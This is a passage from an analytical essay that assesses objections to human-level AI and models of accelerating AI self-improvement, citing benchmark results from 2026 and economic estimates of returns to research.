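Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection is wholly or moderately defused, depending on which assumption is right. Without the Self-Indication Assumption, a narrower argument survives, which is that once nervous systems existed, the remaining steps probably didn't require a series of very unlikely events. This is useful if most of the difficulty in designing AI lies in those later steps, but if it lies in some subtle feature of the neuron, the evolutionary record might not reveal it. Evidence from AI research doesn't have this problem, because we would still be here to observe engineers failing.

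### Gödel's theorem

Several writers have argued that human-level AI is impossible. The oldest of these arguments uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem covers any consistent set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Each such system has a Gödel sentence, a true sentence about numbers that the system cannot prove.

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can equal the mind. He considered a machine claimed to have all of a mathematician's ability. Everything the machine can prove forms a system with a Gödel sentence. Lucas argued that the mathematician can see that this sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so she can do something the machine can't. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument.

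Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) takes the argument seriously but lists three replies. First, human mathematicians make mistakes, so the theorem, which covers only consistent systems, may not apply to what they believe. Second, the mathematician knows that the sentence is true if the system is sound, but to know that it is true, she would have to establish that the system is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that the system cannot prove its own consistency, and it is unclear whether people can do any better without reasoning in a circle. Third, a machine can also add the statement that its axioms are consistent, then do the same for the enlarged system, and so on.

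Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, human-level AI could still be possible. Chalmers notes that the argument for a singularity doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but if brains can use such processes, engineers might build devices that use them too. And a machine that can't prove its own Gödel sentence might still do better than us at physics, law and most of mathematics.

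### Dreyfus and rule-following

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human thought does not consist in applying explicit rules to symbols. At the time, many AI researchers were trying to write down such rules. Chalmers replies that, for Dreyfus, the brain could still be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units, and that engineers can build those too. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained on data, so even if Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules, his objection doesn't show that machines in general will fail to match human intelligence.

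### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) claim that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that the brain is a complex system and that we cannot build mathematical models of complex systems that a computer could run. They kept this core argument in the second edition (2025).

Rapaport (2023) sets out Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. A complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information about it, so a model that only approximates the system will drift further and further from what it really does. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a model that predicts its behaviour.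 Human-level AI is therefore impossible if no such model can exist.

Rapaport answers that "cannot" could mean either that no mathematics we know can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, and they compare it with the proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But mathematicians proved that result by assuming such a program exists and deriving a contradiction, and Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction. They support their claim instead by surveying current methods and citing physicists, including Richard Feynman, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

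This defeats the claim of logical impossibility, but a practical impossibility that lasted long enough would also make the equivalence premise false, because that premise has a time limit. Rapaport's more damaging reply is that human-level AI doesn't need an exact model of a brain. AI has to meet the standard set by people, who act on partial and often mistaken models of the world, so there is no obvious reason why it would need perfect knowledge. We hold conversations with friends without being able to predict exactly what they will say next, and a self-driving car can be safer than a human driver without being mathematically certain to avoid accidents.

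### Learning human behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation and that an algorithm for human-like behaviour exists, but they claim that nobody could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data on what people do in different situations. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. For a situation *s*, let *B*ₛ be the set of human-like behaviours and *B* the set of all possible behaviours. Her task is to find an algorithm *A*, no longer than some limit, such that

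Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the algorithm behaves in a human-like way. The fraction on the right is the probability that random behaviour would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink, but not too fast, as the size of the situations, *n*, increases. If 4 out of 16 behaviours were human-like, the algorithm would need to behave that way only slightly more than 25% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

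According to the theorem, this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps, whereas one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

The proof relies on a puzzle that another computer scientist, Shuichi Hirahara, had already shown to be intractable. The solver receives labelled examples and must decide whether a short program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, with a promise that one of these is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could feed it the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the labels were predictable, and repeated failure would suggest that they weren't. She would then have solved the intractable puzzle quickly,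 which is a contradiction, so her fast method cannot exist.

But the puzzle's examples may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the proof's flaw. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, while the proof requires it to work on any data that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could fail on the puzzle and still succeed on people, because human behaviour is highly structured. The moves in a chess game, for instance, have to obey the rules.

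He shows that the same proof would also imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks had succeeded years before. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Learning is feasible in such cases because the data match the method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to try some patterns before others. For example, networks with a structure that suits images learn from them much more easily than a blind search would.

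One way to repair the proof might be to argue that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, including the scrambling steps of a secret code, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, given how little they can hold in memory. If they use pen and paper, their working could be included in the training data, which may make the behaviour easier to learn. A full repair would also need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

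Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable. They are right that success in principle does not guarantee success in practice, but they overreach in claiming to have proved that the effort will fail. Van Rooij and Guest restate the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) without filling the gap that Guerzhoy found.

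### From matching to surpassing

Brain emulation could satisfy the equivalence premise without leading to machines more intelligent than humans, since making a copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers thinks emulation could still help indirectly, because we could run many emulated researchers on fast hardware, alter them to see what makes them more intelligent, or study them to learn how thinking works. But each of these adds another method to emulation, and the added method would have to be extendible.

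How far engineers can extend machine learning depends partly on what the system learns to do. Dr. Ingenia's algorithm learns to behave like a human, so even perfect success would make it no better than one. A program that learns to win at chess doesn't have this limit, because it can keep winning more often after it has passed the best human player. Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2012 that software had already surpassed people in many fields, but that the methods of chess programs didn't transfer easily to other tasks. The extension premise requires improvement across a wide range of tasks.

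Someone who accepts that machines will match us but thinks progress will stop there has to believe in a limit at our own level. Chalmers considers a limit on intelligence itself, a limit on our ability to create it, and the possibility that more intelligent systems could exist but no easy path leads to them from systems like us. He finds none of these very plausible. The last is probably the easiest to defend, since a larger or busier animal brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, but a machine with a different design and a power supply need not share these constraints. Someone who expects AI to stall *below* human level doesn't need any of these beliefs, because she rejects the equivalence premise instead. Neither does someone who expects governments to stop the research, which would be a defeater.

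### AI against humans in late 2026

Recent tests are more direct evidence than arguments about brains or octopuses. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in unfamiliar environments that resemble simple video games, without explaining the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans solve every environment, while the best AI system scored 0.50% at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

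That last figure depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9% the same day on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The higher score is relevant to what a complete AI system can do, but the lower one is fairer for comparing models, and it is well short of a full score. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is generally intelligent.

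FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it with 50 problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set of 43 for this tier in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch changed the problems, but the corrections alone can hardly explain such a large rise.

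Open-ended research is harder to score, because the researcher has to decide what to try and whether the result is worth anything. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases is a very small sample, and both models are older than Astra.

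These results make it hard to maintain that machines cannot learn unfamiliar rules or solve research-level problems. They don't establish human-level AI, which requires at least average human ability across intellectual tasks. Passing a test in one field is weak evidence of ability in others, and a system could outperform nearly every mathematician at mathematics yet fail at routine office work. Developers can also train systems on the kinds of task a well-known test contains, so a high score may overstate how well a system would do on work that no test covers.

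The mathematics scores are better evidence for the extension premise, at least within mathematics. An average person would probably solve none of the Tier 4 problems, so machine learning did not stop at the average human level in that field. Anyone who expects it to stop at that level in general has to explain why mathematics is an exception.

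## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

If machines pass human level and start designing their successors, progress could speed up, hold steady or nearly stop. I. J. Good assumed it would speed up. Whether it does depends on how much each gain in capability helps produce the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find.

### One equation, three outcomes

Let *A* be the capability of an AI system. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the equation that economists commonly use for self-improvement:

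rate of growth of *A* = *k* × *A*ʳ.

The rate of growth is the capability the system gains per year. The constant *k* scales this rate, and the returns exponent, *r*, determines how much the rate depends on the system's present capability. If *r* is 0, the system gains the same amount every year, regardless of its capability. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the yearly gain, so capability grows by a constant percentage, which is exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the yearly gain, so percentage growth falls as the system improves. If *r* is above 1, percentage growth rises as the system improves.

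Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year. Capability then starts out growing at a rate of 50% a year whatever *r* is, but the paths soon separate:

| Time | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 years | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 years | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

The solutions are (1 + 0.1*t*)⁵ for *r* = 0.8, e^(0.5*t*) for *r* = 1 and 1/(1 − 0.1*t*)⁵ for *r* = 1.2, where *t* is time in years. The last formula divides by zero at *t* = 10.

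The time capability takes to double shows where the infinity comes from. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. With *r* = 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the one before (1.29 years, then 1.13, then 0.98, and so on), so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly ten years.

A small difference in one parameter therefore determines whether capability grows 32-fold in a decade or passes every finite level. We could easily miss this difference, because after one year the three systems are still within about 5% of each other. Ord points out that our measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy, while these models are extremely sensitive to small differences near the borderline.

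Capability still grows without limit when the exponent is below 1. With *r* = 0.8, it passes a thousand times its starting level after about 30 years, compared with 14 years for *r* = 1 and 7.5 years for *r* = 1.2. Growth can also be slow when the exponent is above 1. If *k* were 0.005 instead of 0.5, the system with *r* = 1.2 would grow by only 69% in its first century and would need a thousand years to reach infinity. Someone who expects superintelligence soon therefore has to defend a value of *k* as well as *r*.

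### Where the exponent comes from

The equation doesn't give us any reason to choose one value of *r* over another. To get one, Ord turns to a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, technological progress depends on the number of researchers, *L*, and the level that technology has already reached, *A*:

rate of growth of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

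Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. People working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or have trouble coordinating, so doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their output. The number *β*, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

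With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so progress fades. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth. Better technology supported more people, who made more discoveries.

AI could enlarge the research workforce much faster than population growth does. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let *A* now be their efficiency, meaning how much AI labour we get from a given amount of computing power. The total amount of AI labour is then computing power times efficiency, or *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

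rate of growth of *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

If computing power stays constant, everything in front of *A* is constant too, and we are back to the original equation with

*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Self-improvement accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. For example, let *λ* be 0.7 and *β* be 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which multiplies research output by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. But each further percentage gain now takes 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much research. Dividing 1.62 by 1.41 gives 1.15, so percentage growth is 15% faster than before the doubling, and *r* is 1.2. If we swap the two values, *r* is 0.8 and progress fades.

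Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not by itself refute the premise that self-improvement accelerates. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

But the derivation assumes that AI does all the research and that labour is the only input that grows. It also concerns efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord says it describes a "labour explosion", in which the same computing power runs more and more researchers who are no more intelligent than before. He treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he says that modelling an intelligence explosion remains to be done. If the workforce only grew in size, the case for superintelligence would have to rely on Chalmers's fallback argument about speed and numbers.

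### Adding up the feedback loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for acceleration, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more fertiliser increases a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3. In the growth equation, *r* is the elasticity of the yearly gain with respect to capability. Elasticities are more flexible than exponents because they can change as a system improves.

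The basic model separates the capability of an AI system from the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system to the same level. It affects further progress through two loops:

- In the self-feedback loop, the algorithms that researchers already have make better ones easier or harder to find.
- In the core loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems are better at finding algorithms.

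The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability makes algorithms improve 0.5% faster, the core loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Progress accelerates without any increase in human labour or computing power if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If the self-feedback loop has a strength of 0.5 and the core loop 0.4, the total is 0.9 and progress fades. If AI systems became more useful for research, so that 1% more capability made algorithms improve 0.75% faster, the core loop would rise to 0.6 and the total to 1.1. The model that Ord takes from Jones is a special case, in which the self-feedback loop is 1 − *β*, the core loop is *λ* and their sum is *r*.

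Full automation of AI research would therefore not guarantee acceleration, because the loops could still add up to less than 1 even if AI systems did all the work. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Full automation isn't necessary either, since the condition can be met while people are still contributing. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

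The total may not stay above 1 even if it gets there. Suppose training a system consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process came to need no computing power at all, training would still need half the original amount, so overall efficiency could at most double. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

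Acceleration could also remain narrow. The core loop needs AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, a task whose results a program can often check. The same systems might improve much more slowly at work where success is harder to check or good training data is scarce. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in the broad abilities that superintelligence requires.

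However, the two loops leave out money. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable. With these economic loops included, progress can accelerate even if the software loops alone add up to less than 1. But the economic loops are slower, and they require the outside world to keep supplying chips and electricity.

### Bostrom's ratio

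In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Thorstad explains optimisation power as the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The rate at which intelligence grows therefore equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance by definition, just as a baker's loaves per hour equal her effort per hour divided by the effort needed for one loaf. The equation implies an explosion only with further assumptions about how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as the system becomes more intelligent.

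Bostrom assumes that the system's own optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stayed constant, this would produce exponential growth. But he also assumes that recalcitrance is proportional to 1/*I*, so doubling the system's intelligence makes each further unit half as hard to gain. Dividing by 1/*I* multiplies the growth rate by *I*, which raises *r* to 2 once the system supplies most of the optimisation power. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

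These figures follow from the equation

monthly gain in *I* = 0.0385 × *I* × (1 + *I*),

with *I* starting at 1. In the bracket, the 1 represents a constant human effort and the *I* represents the system's own. If recalcitrance stayed constant instead, we would drop the *I* in front of the bracket. The system would start out improving at exactly the same speed, but after 18 months its intelligence would only have tripled. The assumption that recalcitrance falls is therefore what turns a threefold gain into an infinite one.

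Bostrom supports that assumption with history. He supposes that, before AI contributes much to its own design, its capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort. He says this would roughly match Moore's law, the observed doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, combined with advances in software. If constant effort produces ever larger gains, each unit of improvement must be getting easier.

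Thorstad objects that intelligence hasn't doubled along with hardware, and that the research effort behind each hardware doubling wasn't constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double hardware capacity rose about eighteenfold.

The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, hardware capacity grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort needed per unit of capacity, which is how Bostrom defines recalcitrance, still fell enormously. If capacity were the same as intelligence, *r* would be about 1.8 instead of 2, and growth would still reach infinity. Thorstad's objection therefore depends mainly on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity.

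He also examines five other reasons Bostrom gives for expecting low recalcitrance. Three describe plausible improvements: speeding up or multiplying brain emulations, training AI on more text, and running it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough, or for long enough, to produce superintelligence. The other two are that a single clever insight might be all that is missing, and that a system might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could rapidly redesign itself. Thorstad replies that citing these possibilities restates the hope of an explosion without providing evidence for it.

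*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading-group post on the forum LessWrong, also questions the case for low recalcitrance. According to the post, a new AI system could benefit from hardware and data that earlier systems had left unused, but only once, and much of this has probably happened already. Hardware will probably keep improving, but that helps every software project. The post concludes that the argument for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power.

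Bostrom's 18-month figure depends on an assumption about recalcitrance that his evidence doesn't establish, though none of this shows that recalcitrance is high. The model therefore works better as an illustration of what would happen if recalcitrance fell than as an argument that it will fall.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In all the examples so far, growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that such growth doesn't always do this. It does in these examples because the models raise capability to a fixed power.

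He replaces *k* × *A*ʳ with any function *f*(*A*) that stays positive. A small gain in capability takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed, *f*(*A*), at which the system is improving. Adding up these times for the whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives

*t*\* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, capability reaches infinity at the time *t*\*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

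The function *f*(*A*) = *A* × log *A* fails to meet it. The percentage growth rate rises with log *A*, so capability grows faster than any exponential. But log *A* rises so slowly that the total time is infinite, so capability never becomes infinite. With natural logarithms and a starting level of 2, capability is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

The elasticity of this function is 1 + 1/log *A*, which is always above 1 here. The function therefore always meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration, yet it never produces a singularity. An elasticity above 1 means that growth is accelerating now, whereas the blow-up condition depends on the whole path ahead.

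Ord suggests how such growth could arise. If there are *A* AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of their number, total output is proportional to *A* × log *A*. Kurzweil had already proposed an equation of this form, partly because it avoids infinity. But even a little duplicated effort, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, could slow growth to below this range. Ord would consider the possibility only a minor point of interest if improvement were continuous.

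### Every generation takes time

But improvement comes in steps, because developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, which is how long it takes to cross the gap. We can usually ignore steps that short, but an AI generation may take months or years.

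Suppose each generation adds *A*² to a system's capability, *A*. If capability starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and so on. If each generation takes a year, capability is 2 after one year and over 3 million after five. In the continuous version, where capability grows at a rate of *A*² per year, it becomes infinite after one year.

The stepwise version can't reach infinity on any date, however fast the steps grow, because only finitely many generations fit into the time before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time (the time one trip round the loop takes) shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum. Singular growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

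The best-known example is based on an idea from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Once AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next doubling. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, for a total of four years, the same as in Chalmers's series of ever faster machines.

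Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumed that the price of computing halves every four years at first, then every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His equations reach infinity in about 11 years in his main example, and in anywhere from under five to over 21 years at other levels of spending on the machines. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid as it approaches, but still thought that the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

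Ord's theorem states exactly when a series of generations reaches infinity at a finite date. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. Capability grows without limit as the generations continue.

If an infinite series of AI generations takes a finite total time and capability grows without limit across the series, capability passes every level by a finite date. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many generations finish by any given date. If capability has a ceiling, it stays finite even after infinitely many generations.

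Solomonoff's simplified series meets both conditions. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on shrink too slowly to meet the first, but times of 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 years and so on meet it, adding up to about 1.64 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec likewise found that his own version of Solomonoff's model produces a singularity if the speed of machines grows with the square of the generation number, but not if it grows only in proportion to that number.

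The gain per generation hardly matters for the theorem and can even shrink, as long as the gains add up to infinity. A company's doubling time can therefore be a misleading sign of singular growth. If each generation takes a year and multiplies capability by ten, then a hundred, then a thousand, the doubling time falls towards zero, but a singularity never occurs.

### An explosion without a singularity

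Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink all the way towards zero. They range from decades for a new method of printing chips, to months for a better way of training a model, to seconds for a change to the software around it. The shortest improvement cycles improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of useful changes quickly if nothing else improves. Singular growth is therefore a poor prediction about AI.

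Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capability reaching infinity in finite time, so by their definition this would rule out an explosion. But in Good's sense, an explosion only has to accelerate until it produces superintelligence, which requires a finite amount of growth.

If no doubling in Solomonoff's simplified series can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. There is no singularity, but by the end of the sixth year computers have doubled in speed 30 times and are about a billion times as fast as at the start. This assumes that each doubling takes no more research than the last and that hardware can improve that much. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the version that reaches infinity also depends on them.

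Two loops that Ord uses to illustrate his theorem show how little infinity has to do with speed. In one, the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓ years and so on, and each generation multiplies *A* by 2ᴬ. In the other, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. If both start at 1, they develop as follows:

| | Large gains, times of 1/*n* | Tiny gains, times of 1/*n*^1.01 |
|---|---|---|
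| Reaches infinity? | Never | After about 101 years |
| Capability after about 2 years | A number with 620 digits | Less than 4 |
| Capability after 50 years | Too large to write out | About 70 |

Anyone living through the loop that never becomes infinite would see by far the greater explosion.

Ord expects something less extreme. AI progress is exponential at first, driven by human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can't shrink any further, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, assuming that each generation still raises capability by the same percentage. Finally, progress levels off as it approaches some limit.

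Superintelligence could arrive in this sequence if the limit is high enough, but the equations don't determine the limit. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence, since the design of the starting system, its training data or its hardware could stop it much earlier. Thorstad gives world population as an example of accelerating growth that didn't last. A 1960 model that fitted the growth of the time predicted infinitely many people by 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

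Even a real singularity in some measure of AI would not guarantee superintelligence. Suppose we measure a system by the average time it works before making a mistake. Once it stops making mistakes, this measure becomes infinite, although its success rate has only reached 100%. Ord notes that a similar problem affects the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like the ones in the test, but the system could still be poor at other kinds of work.

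Even a single, lasting speedup in progress could change a great deal. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the acceleration stopped there, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Progress would follow the same curve as before, but people would have a tenth of the time to react to each new system.

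## How strong the self-improvement feedback is measured to be

Whether AI self-improvement leads to self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces and how much more research a better AI system makes possible. Researchers can try to measure both quantities. If they were known precisely, nobody would have to assume an answer, but the existing estimates are rough, and their uncertainty ranges include values above and below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

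### Returns to software research

The longest records are of research by people. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated the ratio *λ*/*β* from Jones's model, where *λ* is the exponent for research effort and *β* is the exponent for ideas getting harder to find. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort. It is above 1 exactly when the returns exponent *r* is, but the two numbers usually differ. In the earlier example, where *λ* was 0.7, *β* was 0.5 and *r* was 1.2, the ratio is 1.4.

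The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of about 0.27. A statistical model that allows for random ups and downs gave about 0.25. If AI research behaved like research in the economy as a whole, automating it would bring a burst of progress that soon faded.

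Returns in software seem to be higher. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into computing power, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, and measured effort by the number of tests. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.54 to 1.12, so the true ratio could be above or below 1.

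The Stockfish estimate also depends on what counts as effort. The program's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Researchers elsewhere had spent years learning how to build such networks, but the count of Stockfish tests includes none of their work. Leaving it out could make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether the missing effort grew faster or slower than the number of tests.

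Erdil and colleagues also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Their median estimates for all four exceed 1, but each rests on a single figure for the average speed of progress, and none rules out a value below 1. They measured effort by counting the people who published in each field. The figure for computer vision also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the argument for acceleration depends on how much work a trained system can do with a given amount of computing power.

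A long record doesn't solve these problems if effort and progress rise together too smoothly. In the US data, their correlation is 0.974, which makes 67 years of data about as informative as three independent observations for estimating *λ* and *β* separately. Erdil and colleagues could not even reject the hypothesis that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that, but anyone who relies on the ratio of 0.25 has to base the belief that research matters on something outside these data.

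Epoch AI considers it very plausible that software returns exceed 1. But it doesn't regard the data as strong evidence that software alone could produce a singularity, partly because software and hardware have historically improved together. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the same question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that software progress could not sustain an acceleration without an additional loop, such as better software leading to better AI researchers.

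### The 15% threshold

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how strong that additional loop would have to be. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. One point is a modest step, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Their calculation amounts to following a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency round the loop:

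1. The gain raises the index by about 0.065 points. This figure comes from the relationship between the index and the computing power that developers used in training, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more computing power.
2. Each point on the index increases research effort by some unknown percentage, *x*. Research effort here combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and the computing power for experiments.
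3. In the long run, 1% more research effort brings about 1% more algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues infer this from estimates that both have been roughly tripling every year.

The original 1% gain therefore leads to a further gain of 0.065 × *x*%. The loop sustains an acceleration if that further gain is more than 1%, so *x* has to be greater than about 15. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

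The last step uses the same ratio that Erdil and colleagues estimated, and the threshold changes a great deal with it. The 15% is Cunningham and colleagues' own figure. The other thresholds below come from putting different estimates into their formula:

| Basis for the returns to research | Returns | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 19% |
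| Efficiency and effort both triple each year | 1 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold and effort triples | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure is high but plausible. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI says that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly by ten times or more. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly an order of magnitude. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, so the self-improvement feedback would be weaker if AI systems were less useful for improving data than for improving algorithms.

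Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but efficiency is growing at the same rate, returns would be lower and the threshold higher.

### The 9% estimate

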